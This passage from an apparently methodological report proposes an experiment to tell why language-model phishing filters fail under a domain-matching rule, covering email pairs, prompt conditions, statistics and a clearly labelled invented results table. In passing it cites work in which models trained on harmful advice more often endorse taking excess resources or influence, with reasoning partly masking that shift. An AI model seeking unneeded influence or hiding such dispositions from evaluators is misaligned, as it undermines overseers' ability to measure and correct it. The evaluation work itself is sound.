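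Adding worked examples to the prompt can raise the lower bound on a model's capability. In Ji and Kim's tests, one example raised Qwen's success at naming the imitated brand from a web address alone from 14.0% to 25.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 28.8% to 36.3%. But one example also lowered a small DeepSeek model's success rate on screenshots from 87.8% to 70.1%. In each case, the higher figure is the better estimate of capability if it holds on new material. New material is needed because someone who tries enough prompts on the same ten emails will eventually find one that blocks them all by luck.

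For phishing, the examples should include legitimate messages, or the model may learn only to be suspicious. In *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation*, Ma, Su and colleagues combine a few examples with rules that experts derive from both scam calls and normal ones. They designed the method for cases where scammers keep changing their story and labelled examples of the latest version are scarce.

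Fine-tuning can raise the bound further, as it did for Gemma 2 9B on spam, but it changes the model. If a model succeeds only after training on thousands of labelled emails, it may have learned a new skill. Success after a handful of examples is better evidence that the model already had the skill. In both cases, success on new emails from unfamiliar domains suggests that the text contained enough evidence, unless the model has only learned to recognise the style of the program that wrote the phishing emails.

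## An experiment that would separate the explanations

No published study appears to test all of these explanations on the same emails and the same model. The design below is this report's own proposal, though most of its parts come from studies described above.

### Pairs of emails that both pass the domain check

The emails come in pairs, one phishing and one legitimate, on the same subject and of similar length. In each email, the sender's domain matches the link's and is obscure, so a famous name can't identify the legitimate one. They differ in other signs, such as the link's path or the sender's request. A model that checks only whether the sender's and link's domains match therefore gets a d' of zero.

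PhishNChips can't supply such pairs. Litvak's rules for the legitimate emails banned urgency, requests for verification and requests for passwords, so style alone could help a model identify many of them. In this experiment, the same writers should produce both emails in each pair under the same rules.

Swapping details between stories removes another shortcut. Suppose a bookkeeper's email about a client's Chase account has a link with "chase" in its path, and a courier's email about a parcel has a link with "dhl" in its path. Exchanging the paths makes both emails suspicious without adding new words to the collection. Dong and colleagues balanced their household-tool questions in a similar way, and a simple classifier trained on the wording of those questions did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. The phishing emails should pass the same check.

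Two phishing investigators then read every email without tools, and a third settles disagreements. Wu and colleagues used this arrangement to classify 3,416 scam pages by type of fraud. A pair enters the main set only if the investigators classify both emails correctly, so missing information is unlikely to explain a model's failures there. Pairs they can't decide go into a second set, used to test whether an outside fact helps.

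The experiment also needs a few dozen emails with mismatched domains. If the domain rule doesn't make a model block more of these, the model isn't following the rule, so obedience to it can't explain the model's other failures.

### The conditions

Every prompt gives the model the same role and asks whether the email is phishing and whether the assistant should block it or let it through. The table lists what the experimenter adds to that prompt.

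| Addition to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the neutral question) | Shows how well the model tells the paired emails apart |
| The domain rule | Reproduces the failure |
| The domain rule, run a second time | Shows how much results vary when nothing has changed |
| The rule and permission to override it | Tests whether the rule overrode detection |
| The rule and a list of other signs to check | Tests whether the rule narrowed attention |
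| An irrelevant instruction as long as the rule, such as how to format dates | Tests whether any extra instruction does the same harm |
| The true age of the domain, with and without the rule | Tests whether the model lacked a fact |
| A placebo fact about the domain, with and without the rule | Measures the effect of adding any fact |
| The rule and a two-part answer, in both orders | Records the model's own assessment while the rule applies |
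| The rule and two lines of filler before the verdict | Measures the effect of writing anything first |

Testing the permission and the list separately, which Litvak's override prompt did not do, shows which of them restores detection.

Each prompt needs several wordings, because a single phrase can have its own effect. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rephrasing an instruction can greatly change a model's score and its rank among other models. Three wordings per prompt, the number Gupta and Tanwisuth used, would be a reasonable minimum. Someone has to check them, since only 84% to 90% of the automatically generated paraphrases in *State of What Art?* were correct. Every wording of the domain rule should keep "primarily" or an equivalent. An extra version with "only" would test Litvak's claim that models treat "primarily" and "only" alike.

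Each wording runs twice, with the meanings of 1 and 0 reversed the second time, to cancel any preference for one digit.

The experimenter should choose the wordings using a separate set of emails, because picking whatever worked best in a pilot exaggerates its effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured how a model's behaviour changes after harmful training. After a pilot on seven traits, Kaplan selected two that had shown the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for them. On one of these traits, self-interest, the estimated shift fell from about 18 points to 12.

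### The two-part answer

In the two-part condition, the model writes two short lines before its verdict. One gives the result of the domain check, and the other gives the model's own assessment of whether the email is phishing, leaving the rule aside. If the model writes that the domains match and that the email looks like phishing, but then lets it through, it has followed the rule over its own stated assessment.

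The model is asked for the domain result first in half of the runs and for the assessment first in the other half, because each line it writes can influence the next. If the model finds less phishing when the assessment comes second, the domain result has probably influenced the assessment.

Asking for an assessment may itself make the model notice the phishing, so the failures that need explaining are those in the ordinary condition, where the model gives only a digit. The two-part answer shows how the model assesses the same emails when asked to.

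Meaningless text can change a model's answer. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then asked whether it would take more resources or influence than a task needed. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate.

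This is why the design includes a filler condition, in which the model copies the subject line and the date before giving its verdict. For models with an adjustable reasoning setting, the experimenter should run the whole test both with and without reasoning.

### How many emails

With n emails, the 95% margin of error on a rate p is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table shows the margin for recall at 50%, where it is widest, and the margin for d' at a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 5%.

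| Pairs of emails | Margin on recall | Margin on d' |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | ±11.5 points | ±0.56 |
| 385 | ±5.0 points | ±0.25 |
| 1,070 | ±3.0 points | ±0.15 |

About 385 pairs would be enough for the large effects seen in PhishNChips. Halving the margin takes four times as many emails.

Comparisons between prompts can be more precise because each email serves as its own control. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two prompts. Suppose a new prompt raises a model's recall from 40% to 50%, with 12% of all the phishing emails changing from allowed to blocked and 2% changing from blocked to allowed. With 385 phishing emails, the margin of error on that 10-point rise is 3.6 points if the analysis compares each email with itself, and 7.0 points if it treats the two sets of verdicts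 as unrelated.

With a margin of 3.6 points, a change must be at least 5.1 points, not just 3.6, for the experiment to detect it four times out of five. That threshold is 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the margin divided by 1.96.

With 385 pairs, 13 conditions, three wordings and two digit codings, each model gives about 60,000 verdicts, three times as many as in PhishNChips. Six runs of one email in a condition give less information than one run each of six different emails. In Miller's worked example, answering each question six times removes five-ninths of the variance in the average score. More repetitions could remove at most two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

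### Analysing the results

The experimenter calculates recall, the false positive rate, d' and c separately for each model, since pooling models can distort d'. To get the margins of error, the experimenter draws pairs at random with replacement, recalculates the results and repeats this thousands of times. Each draw includes all of a pair's verdicts, because those verdicts are not independent. Ignoring this dependence can make results look far too precise. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

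Running the domain rule twice checks the whole procedure, because the true difference between the two runs is zero. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the models. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40, which is the 5% expected by chance.

With 13 conditions, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The experimenter should name the main comparisons in advance and apply a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The software for comparing models described in *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison, not just those the analyst might want to report.

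A claim that d' did not change needs its own test, because a small experiment can miss a change. The experimenter sets a bound beforehand, for example 0.3, and accepts "no change" only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −0.3 and 0.3. When Dong and colleagues used training to shift the criterion of four models, such a test confirmed that d' had stayed nearly constant in two of them but was inconclusive for the other two.

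The temperature should match the deployer's setting. Litvak set it to 0, but Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. At 0, a model that would otherwise block an email 51% of the time always blocks it, and one that would block it 49% of the time never does. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance that remains after unlimited repetition.

### An invented result

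The figures in this example are invented. One model judges 400 pairs, with these results:

| Condition | Phishing blocked | Honest mail blocked | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84% | 10% | 2.28 | 0.14 |
| Irrelevant instruction | 82% | 10% | 2.20 | 0.18 |
| Domain rule | 34% | 4% | 1.34 | 1.08 |
| Rule and permission | 72% | 7% | 2.06 | 0.45 |
| Rule and list of signs | 44% | 5% | 1.49 | 0.90 |
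| Rule and true age of domain | 41% | 4% | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Rule and placebo fact | 37% | 5% | 1.31 | 0.99 |
| Rule and filler lines | 36% | 4% | 1.39 | 1.05 |

When asked the neutral question, the model can tell most of the phishing from similar honest mail, so most of the failures aren't due to missing capability or missing information. Adding the irrelevant instruction makes almost no difference, so the failures come from the content of the domain rule.

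Recall falls by 50 points under the rule. If only the threshold had moved, with d' still at 2.28 and 4% of honest mail blocked, recall would have fallen to 70%. The threshold shift therefore explains about 14 of the 50 points. The other 36 must come from the model making less use of evidence that it could use under the neutral question.

The permission restores 38 of the 50 points. With it, the model blocks 160 phishing emails that it had let through and lets through eight that it had blocked, so the margin of error on the 38 points is about 5 points. The share of legitimate mail blocked rises by only 3 points. The list of signs restores 10 points, which suggests that the model needed permission to act on the signs more than it needed a reminder to look for them. Giving the model the domain's true age restores little more than the placebo does.

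When given only the rule, the model let through 264 phishing emails. The next table shows its two-part answers for those emails when the assessment came first.

| Own assessment | Verdict | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Let through | 150 |
| Phishing | Block | 62 |
| Not phishing | Let through | 52 |

The model labeled 212 of these emails (80%) as phishing, but only 24 of the 264 honest emails paired with them (9%), so it was not flagging emails indiscriminately.

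The 150 emails in the first row are the best evidence of overridden detection. The 62 in the second row fit narrowed attention, because the model blocked them once it had considered the whole email. But the rule may also have overridden detection for these emails, and the model may have blocked them only to be consistent with having already written "phishing". The model did not recognise the remaining 52 as phishing even when asked, so a missing capability could explain up to a fifth of the failures.

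One remaining doubt about the 150 is that asking for an assessment may itself have made the model weigh the other signs. The permission had a large effect without naming any signs, which makes this less likely. The domain rule therefore probably caused most of the failures, mainly by overriding detection, so the deployer should start by adding the permission to the prompt.

### From results to explanations

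Real results will often be less tidy than these. The table includes mixed patterns and some that this experiment could not resolve.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| d' is near zero under every prompt, on emails that the investigators can classify | Missing capability, unless an untried prompt succeeds |
| On emails that the investigators can't classify, the true fact raises d' and the placebo doesn't | Missing information |
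| The rule lowers d', the permission alone restores it, and the model often calls an email phishing but lets it through | Overridden detection |
| The rule lowers d', the list of signs alone restores it, and asking for an assessment makes the model block the email | Narrowed attention |
| The rule raises c, and d' stays within the bound set beforehand | Shifted criterion |
| The rule raises c and lowers d' | A shifted criterion together with overridden detection or narrowed attention |
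| The permission and the list restore d' equally well, and asking for an assessment makes the model block the email | Overridden detection or narrowed attention; verdicts can't decide |
| The irrelevant instruction lowers d' as much as the rule does | Disruption by any added instruction, not obedience to the rule |
| The filler lines change verdicts as much as the two-part answer does | Undecided, because writing anything first has the same effect |
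| The model's judgement of the same email changes with the wording of the neutral question | No consistent judgement for the rule to override |
| The interval for the change in d' includes zero but extends past the bound | Undecided without more emails |

All of these conditions can be run on closed models through their ordinary interfaces. When the verdicts can't show whether the rule overrode the model's detection of phishing or narrowed its attention, the experimenter needs a model with public weights to add a probe and copy activations between runs with and without the rule.

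Both emails in a pair should be in the same set, either the probe's training data or its test data, as the 355 pairs of images were in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026).

A probe alone would not be enough to separate the explanations. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true from false premises with 0.77 accuracy, but removing what it found changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than a control did.
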